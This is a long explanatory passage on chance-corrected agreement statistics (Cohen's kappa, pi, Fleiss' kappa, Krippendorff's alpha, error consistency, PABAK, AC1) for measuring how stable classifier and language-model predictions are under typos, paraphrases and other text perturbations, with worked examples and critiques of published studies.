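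The French results suggest that the same explanation applies to misspelled text. Based on the counts in the table above, heavy edits changed wrong answers roughly two to four times as often as right ones, and between 61% and 78% of the changed wrong answers became right. Two of the seven French tasks have only two options, so a changed wrong answer there is always right, but the figures still suggest that the correct answer was often the model's second choice.

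Dutta and colleagues also offer evidence that flips matter to users. They had GPT-4 score the compressed models' replies in MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. Models with many flips wrote noticeably worse replies than the originals, despite similar benchmark accuracy. This supports counting flips in compressed models, since the damage from compression affects everything a model does. The argument is weaker for typos, because a typo affects one input and leaves the model intact. A high flip rate on misspelled questions doesn't necessarily mean that the model writes worse replies to correctly spelled ones.

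### The model that always gives the same label

A classifier can have a low flip rate without understanding the text. Yan and colleagues point out that an updated model can avoid every negative flip by copying the old model, including its mistakes. In a perturbation test, a classifier that ignores its input and calls every film review positive has a flip rate of 0% and a raw agreement of 100%. Both scores are better than Model A's, although the classifier gets only half the reviews right.

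The problem also affects less extreme models. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of the reviews positive both before and after the perturbation, but chooses them at random each time. It would label about 90.25% of the reviews positive twice and 0.25% negative twice, giving a raw agreement of 90.5%. Model B, which labels four out of five original reviews correctly, has a raw agreement of only 72%. Yan and colleagues deal with a similar problem by dividing the negative flip rate by the rate they would expect from two unrelated models, which is a simple correction for chance.

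## The case for correcting agreement for chance

A classifier that picks labels at random can have higher raw agreement than Model B if it picks the same label nearly every time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for the agreement that two unrelated sets of labels would reach by chance. In a perturbation test, the model's predictions before and after the perturbation take the place of the two human raters.

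### From raw agreement to kappa

The calculation starts with the label shares. Let *p₁* be the share of texts that get the first label before the perturbation and *q₁* the share that get it afterwards, and likewise for the other labels. If the two sets of predictions were unrelated, a share *p₁q₁* of the texts would get the first label both times. Adding up over all labels gives

expected agreement = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …

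Models A and B each label half the reviews positive and half negative, both before and after perturbation. For each model, the agreement expected by chance between the original and perturbed predictions is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%.

Raw agreement can exceed expected agreement by at most one minus expected agreement. Kappa is the fraction of that distance the model covers:

kappa = (raw agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

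Model A: (0.98 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.96

Model B: (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44

For the random classifier that labels 95% of reviews positive, raw agreement and expected agreement are both 90.5%, so its kappa is 0.

The same formula can be written with flips:

kappa = 1 − (flip rate / expected flip rate)

Two unrelated sets of predictions with Model B's label shares would differ on 50% of the reviews. Model B's predictions before and after perturbation differ on 28%, which is 56% of the rate expected by chance, so its chance-corrected agreement is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44. Yan and colleagues' correction of the negative flip rate follows the same idea.

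Kappa is 1 when no label changes, 0 when the predictions before and after perturbation match only as often as unrelated predictions would, and negative when they match less often than that. If a model predicts two labels equally often and the perturbation flips every prediction, kappa is −1.

### What a kappa of 0.44 is equivalent to

The best argument for kappa comes from a simple model of damage. Suppose a perturbation leaves most predictions alone, but for a random share *r* of the texts it replaces the model's label with one drawn at random from the model's usual label shares. The label shares stay the same overall. Write *E* for expected agreement. A redrawn label matches the old one with probability *E*, so

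raw agreement = (1 − r) + rE = 1 − r(1 − E)

kappa = [1 − r(1 − E) − E] / (1 − E) = (1 − r)(1 − E) / (1 − E) = 1 − r

Expected agreement cancels out. Kappa therefore gives the share of predictions that survived, whatever the number of labels and however common each one is. The flip rate doesn't, as a perturbation that randomizes 20% of predictions shows:

| Label shares | Expected agreement | Flip rate | Kappa |
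|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels, 50% each | 50% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Two labels, 95% and 5% | 90.5% | 1.9% | 0.80 |
| Four labels, 25% each | 25% | 15% | 0.80 |
| Ten labels, 10% each | 10% | 18% | 0.80 |

The damage is the same in every row, but the flip rate in the last row is more than nine times the rate in the second.

By this argument, we would expect Model A's kappa of 0.96 if the typos had randomized 40 of its 1,000 answers. About half of the 40 would keep their old label by chance, leaving the 20 flips in the table. Model B's kappa of 0.44 corresponds to 560 randomized answers and 280 flips.

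Real perturbations don't work like this. Yu and colleagues found that flips on misspelled French were concentrated in close decisions, so Model B's 560 should be read as a measure, not as a literal count of answers that typos wiped out.

The proof also needs the label shares to stay the same. Suppose a model labels 800 reviews positive and 200 negative, and a perturbation sets a random fifth of all the labels to negative. This changes 160 positive labels and leaves 640 positive. Raw agreement is 84%, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 58.4%, and kappa is 0.62 instead of 0.80. Kappa may therefore differ from the share of surviving answers when a perturbation pushes predictions towards one label.

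### Pi, Fleiss' kappa and alpha

Three related coefficients appear in the same literature. All three compare observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, but they calculate expected agreement differently and apply to different numbers of raters.

| Coefficient | Label shares behind expected agreement | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater's own | Two |
| Scott's pi | Both raters' labels combined | Two |
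| Fleiss' kappa | All raters' labels combined | Any number, the same for every item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | All raters' labels combined, with a small-sample correction | Any number, with gaps allowed |

In the example with 800 positive labels before and 640 after, Scott's pi uses the combined shares of 72% and 28%. This raises expected agreement from 58.4% to 59.7% and gives a pi of 0.60, compared with a kappa of 0.62. Pi is never higher than kappa, and the two are equal only when the label shares are the same before and after perturbation. One argument for using pi in a perturbation test is that a model has a fault if it starts labeling everything negative when the text contains typos. Kappa partly discounts this fault because it treats the new label shares as a second rater's normal tendency. The difference between pi and kappa is usually small, and it is zero for Models A and B.

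For more than two raters, Fleiss' kappa uses the share of matching pairs among all the ratings an item received. This suits repeated runs of a language model. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) studies the labelling of unhelpful patterns of thought in text. Because a text can show several patterns at once, the study treats each pattern as a separate yes-or-no question and calculates Fleiss' kappa over five runs of the same model. GPT-4's labels agreed more across runs than GPT-4o's did.

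Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For two sets of predictions on *n* texts, with unordered labels, alpha equals pi + (1 − pi)/(2*n*). Model B's pi is 0.44 and its alpha is 0.4403, so the small-sample correction makes no practical difference with 1,000 reviews. Unlike pi, alpha can take into account the distance between labels. On a ten-point scale, a move from 6 to 7 can count as a much smaller disagreement than a move from 6 to 1.

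### How large the correction can be

Many researchers now use language models as judges, which read two chatbot replies and say which is better. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 such judges with human labels. On 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an exact match of 84.9% with the human labels, but a kappa of only 0.511. Here the two raters are a model and a person, but the formula is the same, and rearranging it gives the expected agreement that the two figures imply:

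(0.849 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) = 0.69

For all 21 judges, exact match was between 34 and 41 points higher than kappa. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to the three possible labels (first reply, second reply or tie), which they say are balanced and give an expected agreement of about one third. But with that expected agreement, an exact match of 84.9% gives a kappa of 0.77, which is only about 8 points lower. They also write that balanced labels raise expected agreement, but an even split gives the lowest expected agreement possible for two raters with the same label shares.

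A more likely explanation is that the two figures cover different comparisons. Exact match leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, but Norman and colleagues don't mention excluding them from kappa. If kappa includes them and expected agreement is about one third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to a raw agreement of 67%. About half of the 34-point gap would then come from including ties, and the rest from correcting for chance.

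Their results on JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively correct answers, suggest a similar mismatch. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the answer key on 96.4% and 95.6% of items, with kappas of 0.841 and 0.875. These figures imply expected chance agreement of 77% and 65%. But two judges that each disagree with the same key on fewer than 5% of items must have nearly the same label shares, so their expected agreement can differ by at most 8 points. The match rates and kappas therefore can't all describe the same items.

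The effect of the correction is easier to see on RewardBench, the third benchmark. Norman and colleagues shuffled the order of the replies, so the reply in each position was correct about half the time. When two labels are equally common, the gap between raw agreement and kappa equals the rate of disagreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with the key on 4.4% of items, and its gap was 5.9 points. The gaps are smaller on RewardBench than on MT-Bench partly because of the labels and partly because the judges made fewer mistakes there.

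Norman and colleagues also found that a judge with a high coefficient between repeated runs can still be sensitive to the order of the replies. Qwen 3 8B had an alpha of 0.992 across runs on identical MT-Bench comparisons, the highest of the judges tested this way, but it changed its verdict on 18.9% of the comparisons when they swapped the two replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slightly lower alpha of 0.977 but changed only 3.5% of its verdicts.

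### Kappa between prompts

*The ICL Consistency Test*, by Weber, Bruni and Hupkes, is an early use of kappa to compare a language model's predictions on the same texts under different prompts. In each item, the model labels a claim as true, false or impossible to settle from a given passage. One item pairs a passage about the rapper Lil Jon's career with the claim that he spent much of his time in China.

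Weber and colleagues put two or five solved examples before the item in each prompt. They also varied whether the examples came from the same task, whether their labels were balanced, and how the instruction was worded, among other things. The combinations make 96 set-ups, all tested on the same 600 items. The researchers calculated a kappa for each factor and averaged these to measure the model's overall consistency.

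The eight models tested were four sizes of LLaMA, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and four of Alpaca, which is LLaMA with extra training in following instructions. The highest kappa for any model and factor was 0.75. That is equivalent to randomizing a quarter of the predictions, or to a flip rate of about 17% if the three labels are equally common. Alpaca was generally more consistent than LLaMA, and only Alpaca's consistency improved with size.

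The test reports accuracy beside kappa, and both are needed. An instruction that improves accuracy has to change some predictions. If it raises accuracy from 40% to 60%, at least 20% of the predictions must change, and with three equally common labels kappa can't be above 0.7. A low kappa for that factor would partly reflect the improvement, so Weber and colleagues also estimate how much each factor raises or lowers accuracy on average. They found two groups of instructions that both gave high accuracy but produced very different predictions, a difference they could not have seen from accuracy alone.

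A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement. The paper's description of the metric says this correctly, but two of its captions wrongly say that 0 indicates a complete change of predictions. With three equally common labels, a model with a kappa of 0 still gives the same answer a third of the time. If every prediction changed, kappa would be −0.5.

Weber and colleagues also worry that a model could score well by always giving the same label. They measured how varied each model's predictions were and found that the smaller LLaMA models leaned more towards a single label, so they suggest that the kappas of these models may be too high. For a comparison between two set-ups, the formula already deals with this:

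- If a model gives one label to every item in one set-up and varied labels in the other, raw agreement equals expected agreement and kappa is exactly 0.
- If it gives the same single label to every item in both set-ups, raw and expected agreement are both 100%. Kappa is then 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

The always-positive film classifier from earlier, which has perfect raw agreement, is in the second group. It gets no score, which is reasonable because its predictions contain no information that a perturbation could destroy. Recording such cases as 1 would inflate the average, but that is a mistake in handling the data.

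The worry is stronger when a single kappa pools predictions from many set-ups, because differences in their label shares can inflate it. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports this effect among human annotators, whose pooled kappa was higher than the average of the kappas for each quality they rated.

### Alpha across repeated runs and reworded prompts

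Social scientists have long used these coefficients to check whether human annotators agree, and some now apply the same check to language models. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Törnberg, 2024) advises researchers to write several paraphrases of their prompt, run each on a sample of their data, and measure how well the labels agree using Krippendorff's alpha.

Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, turned this into an automatic procedure with two scores. For the first, the model labels the same texts 30 times with an identical prompt, and each run counts as a rater. For the second, another program writes ten paraphrases of the prompt, and each version counts as a rater. They repeated this second test at 25 settings of the paraphrasing program's temperature. Low temperatures give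 close rewordings, and high ones give looser versions that may no longer describe the same task.

The test used GPT-3.5 on six datasets, each with two versions of the task and up to 500 texts. The tasks included guessing a US senator's party from a tweet, placing British party manifestos on the left or right, judging the tone of news articles, and sorting survey answers about the most important issue facing the country. When the same prompt was repeated, alpha quickly settled at a high value for most tasks. Alpha was lowest for predicting how people voted from short profiles that left out their party and ideology.

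Rewording the prompt reduced agreement more. Barrie and colleagues use an alpha of 0.8 as a rough guide to good agreement, a convention from human coding. Even at fairly low temperatures, alpha fell below 0.8 or varied widely on several tasks, including the survey answers, the news articles, the short voter profiles and a task about whether tweets were for or against Donald Trump. Scores at high temperatures are less informative about the model, because a garbled instruction should change the labels.

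Malformed answers can also lower alpha, which counts each one as another label unless they are filtered out. When Barrie and colleagues removed answers that weren't in the requested format, the scores for the survey answers rose sharply, so the low scores had mostly come from formatting errors rather than from changes in the model's answer on the issue. The same filter did little for the short voter profiles, which gave the model too little information.

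Agreement scores also depend on the choice of distance between labels. With an identical prompt, placing manifestos on a scale from 1 to 10 was among the most stable tasks, although it looks harder than choosing left or right. This may be partly because Barrie and colleagues scored it with squared differences, which penalize a change from 6 to 7 very little.

(Anyone who implements alpha from the paper's appendix should know that the formula for observed disagreement lacks a division by the number of raters minus one. With two raters this changes nothing. With 30, random labels would score about −28 instead of 0. The published scores come from an existing software package, so they are probably unaffected.)

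An advantage of these coefficients is that they allow comparison with people, whereas nobody has a comparable collection of human accuracy drops under reworded instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses this comparison to decide how consistent a model judge should be when its prompt changes. Ten annotators rated 650 items, with at least three ratings per item. The paper also cites earlier work in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered annotators' agreement from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, even though they confirmed that the task was the same. It seems unfair to call a model fragile for a change as large as the one people show.

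Kappa values can be compared only when they are on the same scale. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports an average pairwise kappa of 0.71 for its annotators after normalizing the coefficients to run from 0 to 1. If the normalization was the usual conversion from a scale of −1 to 1, the ordinary kappa would be 0.42.

### Kappa when the text itself changes

Studies that perturb text and report kappa don't always calculate it between the predictions before and after the edits. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) adds typos, synonyms, stray words and OCR-style errors to student answers graded by a language model, and reports both accuracy and kappa for each type of edit. Synonyms lowered the scores most, while paraphrases had almost no effect or improved them slightly. In some of the failures, the synonym had changed the meaning of the student's answer, so the edit wasn't label-preserving.

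The kappa in that study appears to measure agreement with the reference grades, which makes it a chance-corrected form of accuracy. For the film reviews, kappa against the correct labels falls from 0.60 to 0.56 after the perturbation for both Model A and Model B. The fall is the same because gains and losses cancel out, as they do in the accuracy drop. A paper can therefore report kappa under perturbation without showing the difference between 20 flips and 280.

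*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) also uses kappa, but to measure how far raters agree with one another on each version of a text. The study altered descriptions of medical cases by swapping or removing the patient's gender, making the language more hesitant or more colourful, or turning the case into a conversation or a summary. Medical students and four language models then answered three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient could manage at home. The students' Fleiss' kappa values were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. For the changes of gender and style, they were about 0.12 lower on average than the models' values.

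Computing Fleiss' kappa separately on the original and altered cases doesn't measure whether predictions survive the perturbation. If three raters agreed on every original case, then all reversed their answer to every altered one, kappa would be 1 for both sets.

To measure survival under changes of gender and style, Gourabathina and colleagues use mutual information, which is how much the answer before the change reveals about the answer after it. It was higher for the students than for the models, and they conclude that the models are more sensitive to these changes. But mutual information is limited by how varied the answers are. The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or other resources, and a rater who says "no" every time has a mutual information of 0 without ever changing an answer. Two invented raters show how far this can mislead:

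| Share of "yes" answers, before and after | Flip rate | Mutual information (natural logarithm) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0% | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Mutual information barely distinguishes a rater who changes one answer in five from one who changes none. Kappa distinguishes them clearly, although it has problems too when one label is this common. The models in the study may well be more sensitive than the students, but mutual information can't show this when their label shares differ so much.

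For conversations and summaries, Gourabathina and colleagues switch to the flip rate, which was higher for the students than for the models. However, no student saw two versions of the same case, so the answers from before and after the perturbation came from different people. The students' Fleiss' kappa was 0.2 to 0.4, so they would often have disagreed about identical text.

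## Whether an unchanged wrong answer counts as robust

Model A gives 980 of the 1,000 film reviews the same label before and after the text is altered, and 200 of those labels are wrong both times. Each of the 200 raises raw agreement and kappa, just as a correct label would, but lowers accuracy on the altered texts. People who prefer agreement and people who prefer accuracy therefore disagree about whether a fifth of Model A's answers count as robust.

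The accuracy drop doesn't answer this question, because texts that the model gets wrong both before and after perturbation add nothing to the drop. A classifier that gets every review wrong both times has an accuracy drop of zero. The share of texts that the model gets right both times is a simple measure that doesn't count repeated mistakes as successes. It is 78% for Model A and 65% for Model B.

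### Predictable mistakes and useful answers

One argument for counting a repeated mistake as robust is that it is predictable. If Model A always reads sarcastic reviews as praise, its owner can notice the pattern and send sarcastic reviews to a person. A mistake that appears only with some spellings is much harder to find. *Same Question, Different Answers*, which tests 13 language models on paraphrased questions, adds an argument from fairness. People word the same question differently depending on their dialect and how well they know the language, so an inconsistent model treats them differently.

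Another argument is that robustness and skill are separate properties. A classifier that is 60% accurate and never changes a label isn't sensitive to typos at all. If its wrong answers count against its robustness, it can't score above 60%, and the score mostly repeats its accuracy.

The opposing argument is that users need right answers, which is also the reason for measuring accuracy. A measure that doesn't account for skill can favour a model nobody would want to use. The table gives results from *Same Question, Different Answers* on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The paper labels each response correct, incorrect or not attempted, and compares the label for the original wording with the most common label across the paraphrases.

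| Model | Correct on original wording | Not attempted | Label changed | Correct on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 11.7% | 13.9% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 15.7% | 4.4% | 6.9% | 8.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.4% | 97.1% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Of the three models, Qwen-2.5 7B is the most robust when measured by how often its labels change, but the least robust when measured by how many questions it answers correctly in every wording. Its consistency has some value, since a model that reliably declines to answer is better than one that sometimes makes things up, but Qwen almost never answers a question.

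### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, wanted to know whether image-recognition networks use the same strategy as people. Equal accuracy doesn't show this, because two systems can be right equally often and fail on completely different images. If they do use the same strategy, they should at least fail on the same images. (The reverse doesn't follow, because different strategies can produce the same errors.)

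One study compared how 16 networks and human volunteers sorted altered pictures, such as silhouettes and line drawings, into 16 categories. It scored each answer only as right or wrong, then calculated Cohen's kappa on those scores and called the result error consistency. The networks were more consistent with one another than people were. On two of the three kinds of altered picture, the consistency between networks and people was close to zero.

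In a perturbation test, the two observers are the same model before and after the edit. If *a* and *b* are its accuracies,

expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

For both film-review models, the agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.22, or 66.8%. The observed agreement is the share of reviews that the model classifies correctly both times or incorrectly both times.

Model A: (0.98 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) = 0.94

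Model B: (0.72 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) = 0.16

The kappas on labels were 0.96 and 0.44. Because there are only two labels, the observed agreement is the same whether kappa is calculated on labels or on correctness, but the expected agreement is 50% for labels and 66.8% for correctness.

Error consistency uses the answer key, but a repeated mistake still raises the score. It separates robustness from skill better than kappa on labels does. If Model B's mistakes before and after the typos were unrelated, it would get 44 reviews wrong both times. The actual number is 70, so the typos come close to reshuffling which reviews the model gets wrong. Kappa on labels partly hides this, because a model's two predictions for a review match whenever both are correct, which happens often if the model is accurate. A model with the same accuracies as Model B and completely unrelated mistakes would still have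 a kappa of 0.34 on labels, so most of Model B's 0.44 comes from being right about 80% of the time.

The disadvantage is that high accuracy skews the right-or-wrong table heavily toward "right". Suppose a model's accuracy on the same reviews falls from 98% to 96% because it gets 20 more wrong and corrects none. Like Model A, it changes 2% of its labels, and if the labels stay balanced, its kappa on labels is also 0.96. But expected agreement on right or wrong rises to 94.2%, and error consistency falls to 0.66. No model with those two accuracies could score higher. A paper that reports a kappa of 0.66 therefore has to specify whether it was calculated on labels or on right and wrong, because the same predictions could produce 0.96 on labels.

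### Two different wrong answers

With more than two labels, a model can give one wrong answer to the original text and a different wrong answer to the perturbed text. Error consistency counts this as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, object that it overstates how similar two models are. They say that two models that are always wrong in different ways would score 1, but the score is undefined in that case because observed and expected agreement are both 100%. The objection does hold for two models that get the same 60% of questions right and give different wrong answers to the rest. Their error consistency is 1, although their answers differ on 40% of the questions.

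Goel and colleagues propose a measure called CAPA that counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities a model assigns to the options. For each question, they multiply the two probabilities for each option and add up the products. The sum is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the model's probabilities would match. They correct for chance with the same formula as kappa. To calculate the agreement expected by chance, they use the average probability on the correct option and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. If there are two options and only the final answers are available, CAPA equals error consistency.

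CAPA was designed to compare different models, and its use of probabilities causes a problem in a perturbation test. If a classifier gives one label 51% and the other 49% on every review, and the typos don't change these probabilities, two labels drawn from them would match about 50% of the time. That is also the expected agreement, so CAPA is about 0. A low value can therefore mean that the model was unsure even without the typos.

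*Same Question, Different Answers* shows how much the treatment of wrong answers matters in practice. On factual questions, two different wrong answers both get the label "incorrect" and so count as consistent. On maths problems, the paper calculates its measures twice, once on right or wrong and once on the final answer itself. The table gives the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of a problem from MATH-500 lead to different results:

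| Model | Accuracy on original wording | Different on right or wrong | Different final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 30.0% | 11% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 49.2% | 15% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 3% | 5% |

Llama-3 8B looks more stable than Llama-3.1 8B when answers are scored only as right or wrong, but its actual answers vary much more. It gets most problems wrong, often giving a different wrong answer for each wording. These mistakes are unpredictable, so a measure that credits repeated mistakes for being predictable has to compare the answers themselves. The choice of measure matters little for GPT-4.1, which gives few wrong answers.

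### Leaving out what the model never gets right

*Mind the instructions*, which compares predictions under different prompts, uses a compromise. It calculates kappa on labels, but only for items that the model gets right in at least one of the two conditions. A repeated mistake therefore counts neither for nor against the model. The stated purpose is to make kappa depend less on accuracy.

For Model B, this removes the 70 reviews it misclassifies both times and leaves 930, of which 650 (69.9%) keep the same label. If the 70 were split evenly between the two labels, expected agreement is still 50%, and kappa falls from 0.44 to (0.699 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.40. For Model A, 800 reviews remain and kappa falls from 0.96 to 0.95.

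These are small changes, but selecting items by their outcome also changes the meaning of the scale. With two labels, every review removed is one on which the predictions agreed, so raw agreement can only fall. A kappa of 0 no longer corresponds to chance. The table shows the three calculations for a model whose mistakes before and after the perturbation are unrelated, assuming two equally common labels and the same accuracy both times:

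| Accuracy | Kappa on labels, all items | Kappa on labels, items right at least once | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |

In this case the selection makes kappa depend more on accuracy. Only error consistency stays the same as accuracy rises.

The paper found that larger models and those trained to follow instructions were more consistent, but some of that gain could come from higher accuracy. Its task had three labels, and its large models scored anywhere from below chance to 67%. If the labels were equally common and the mistakes unrelated, the selected kappa would rise from −0.20 for a model that guesses to 0.14 for one that is 60% accurate.

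The selection also scores different models on different items. Model A's kappa covers 800 reviews, while Model B's covers 930, including many that Model A never got right. An experimenter who wants to ignore repeated mistakes could more simply report how many predictions changed from right to wrong and how many changed from wrong to right.

### Predictions that should not survive

The edits discussed so far leave the correct answer unchanged. When an edit makes a text meaningless, an unchanged prediction may be a fault. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) sorted, reversed or shuffled the words of texts, among other changes, and asked crowd workers whether the results made sense. The workers judged about 94% of the sorted texts meaningless, compared with 8% of the originals.

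Gupta and colleagues argue that a reliable model should then pick a label at random and with low confidence, so it should agree with its original predictions about as often as chance. RoBERTa agreed far more often. On film reviews with the words in alphabetical order, it kept its label 83.3% of the time, against 50% for random choice. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, sorting the words of the second sentence left 79.1% of the labels unchanged, against 33.3% for random choice. If the labels are equally common, these figures correspond to kappas of 0.67 and 0.69. A higher kappa is worse in this test, although it would be better in a test with typos.

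Whether RoBERTa really is worse depends on the task. The crowd workers judged whether a text was comprehensible, not whether its label could still be guessed. A review containing "dull" and "lifeless" is probably negative in any word order. The case against RoBERTa is stronger on MNLI, where word order often determines who did what to whom.

Taware, Varat and colleagues (2021), in *ShufText*, ran a similar test on texts that each model had first classified correctly. BERT kept its label on 83.0% of shuffled film reviews, and a simpler network kept its label on 93.3%. They consider the higher figure worse because it suggests that the model relies on keywords. The percentage of labels kept is one minus the attack success rate, so a researcher who treated shuffling as harmless noise would call the simpler network more robust. Zhang and colleagues did include shuffled words among their types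 of noise.

Part of the problem is that these models could not reject a text. When Taware and colleagues added a class for shuffled sentences and retrained BERT, it put 98% of shuffled test reviews in that class, and its accuracy on normal reviews barely changed. A model that rejected every meaningless text would agree with its original labels 0% of the time, so chance agreement is the right target only for a model that must choose one of the original labels.

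Other edits change the correct answer but leave the text meaningful. For these, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) update the answer key in *FLUKE*, as Moradi and Samwald did for negated reviews. The FLUKE test set covers 17 kinds of edit, from spelling mistakes to negation and dialect. For the four classification tasks, annotators checked that each edit was fluent and made the intended change, then labelled the edited text without seeing the original label. The researchers discarded texts whose label was unclear.

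Three of their edits to maths problems show the possible outcomes:

- A problem about running, rewritten in Singlish (Singaporean creole English), keeps its answer.
- In a class of 12 boys and 12 girls, a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on varsity, and the question asks how many students are not. Changing "are on varsity" to "are not on varsity" changes the answer from 17 to 7.
- Replacing "blue birds" with "sprat birds", using an invented word, makes it impossible to count the blue birds, so the researchers reject the edit.

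Otmakhova and colleagues then count changes between right and wrong in both directions, as Dutta and colleagues do, but with the updated answer key. With two labels, this score differs from the flip rate only when an edit changes the correct answer. After such an edit, a model that keeps its old label always moves between right and wrong and counts as a failure, while a model that switches labels counts as a success. A model that is wrong both before and after an edit still counts as a success. Otmakhova and colleagues deliberately count corrections as failures, because a model that needs a particular wording to get the answer right is still relying on the wording.

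On the maths problems, five language models switched between right and wrong answers on an average of 12.8% of negated items, compared with 0.8% of misspelled ones. Many of the negated problems had new answers, and the models often failed to account for the change.

### Edits that nobody checked

An experimenter can't tell from the type of edit whether the correct answer will change. In *FLUKE*, negation changed the label of 53% of the film-review sentences. Assuming that negation always reverses sentiment would therefore mislabel almost half of them, and assuming that it never does would mislabel the rest.

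Unnoticed changes to the correct label distort both accuracy and agreement. Suppose typos or synonyms reverse the sentiment of 50 of the 1,000 film reviews, but the reviews keep their original labels. A perfect classifier would change its prediction on those 50, and the experimenter would record a flip rate of 5%, an accuracy drop of 5 points and, with balanced labels, a kappa of 0.90. A classifier that ignored the changed words would have no flips, no accuracy drop and a kappa of 1.

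The size of the error depends on the measure. If a classifier that is 80% accurate reverses its label on each of the 50, about 40 answers appear to change from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. The flip rate rises by 5 points, but the accuracy drop rises by only 3 because the apparent gains offset some of the losses. Unchecked edits can make a model look inconsistent even when its accuracy barely changes, which is the pattern that supporters of agreement measures look for.

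*Same Question, Different Answers* used a language-model judge and a second automatic filter to remove paraphrases that changed the question. People then checked about 1,250 pairs. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, their judgments matched the automatic check 92.4% of the time. GPT-4.1's accuracy there fell from 94.0% on the original wording to an average of 89.7% on the paraphrases. If faulty paraphrases caused most of the 7.6% disagreement, they could account for the whole 4.3-point drop.

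The paper also repeated the test with GPT-5 as a second judge, keeping only the paraphrases that both judges accepted. The share of problems on which the original answer and the majority answer differed fell from 2.66% to 1.35% for GPT-4.1-Mini and from 3.09% to 1.98% for GPT-4.1, but only from 13.68% to 13.10% for Llama-3 8B. The overall pattern held, as the paper concludes, but the stricter filtering removed about half of the apparent inconsistency for GPT-4.1-Mini. Faulty paraphrases matter most for accurate models, because those models rarely change their answers for other reasons.

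## What happens when one label dominates

If a model gives nearly every text the same label, the agreement expected by chance is close to 100%. Raw agreement can't exceed it by much, so a small number of flips can bring Cohen's kappa close to zero. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox and usually discuss it in medicine, where two doctors may agree that almost every patient is healthy.

In a perturbation test, expected agreement depends on how often the model predicts each label, not on how often each label is correct. These frequencies can differ greatly. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to select studies for a review of research on generative AI in computer science teaching. Only 34 of 8,277 abstracts belonged in the review, but before any training for the task, the model selected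 about 94% of all the abstracts. In a perturbation test of the model at that stage, the dominant label would be "include", even though the correct label is almost always "exclude".

A balanced test set therefore limits the paradox for accurate models but doesn't prevent it altogether. If half of the reviews in a test are negative, a classifier that labels 95% of them positive gets at most 55% right. A classifier that gets 80% right can give the same label to at most 70% of the reviews, and a 70/30 split has little effect on kappa. Accurate models run into the paradox when the correct labels are lopsided, as in a search for a few threatening messages among thousands of ordinary ones.

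### Eighty flips with different label shares

Suppose two models each classify 1,000 texts, and a perturbation flips 80 of each model's predictions, 40 in each direction. The first model labels half the texts positive, and the second labels 95% of them positive.

| Label before | 50/50 model: positive after | 50/50 model: negative after | 95/5 model: positive after | 95/5 model: negative after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
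| Positive | 460 | 40 | 910 | 40 |
| Negative | 40 | 460 | 40 | 10 |

Both models have a flip rate of 8% and a raw agreement of 92%, but their kappas are far apart:

50/50 model: expected agreement = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa = (0.92 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.84

95/5 model: expected agreement = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16

Two popular alternatives keep kappa's formula but calculate expected agreement differently. The first is the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed in 1993. With two labels, it sets expected agreement at 50% whatever the label shares:

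PABAK = (raw agreement − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 2 × raw agreement − 1

Both models: 2 × 0.92 − 1 = 0.84

PABAK also equals one minus twice the flip rate, so it contains the same information on a different scale. Its other names include the G-index and the S coefficient. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for NLP, gives S for *k* labels as 1 − flip rate × *k*/(*k* − 1).

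The second alternative is AC1, from Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. Let *p* be the share of positive labels, averaged over the two sets of predictions. For two labels,

expected agreement = 2p(1 − p)

50/50 model: 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and AC1 = (0.92 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.84

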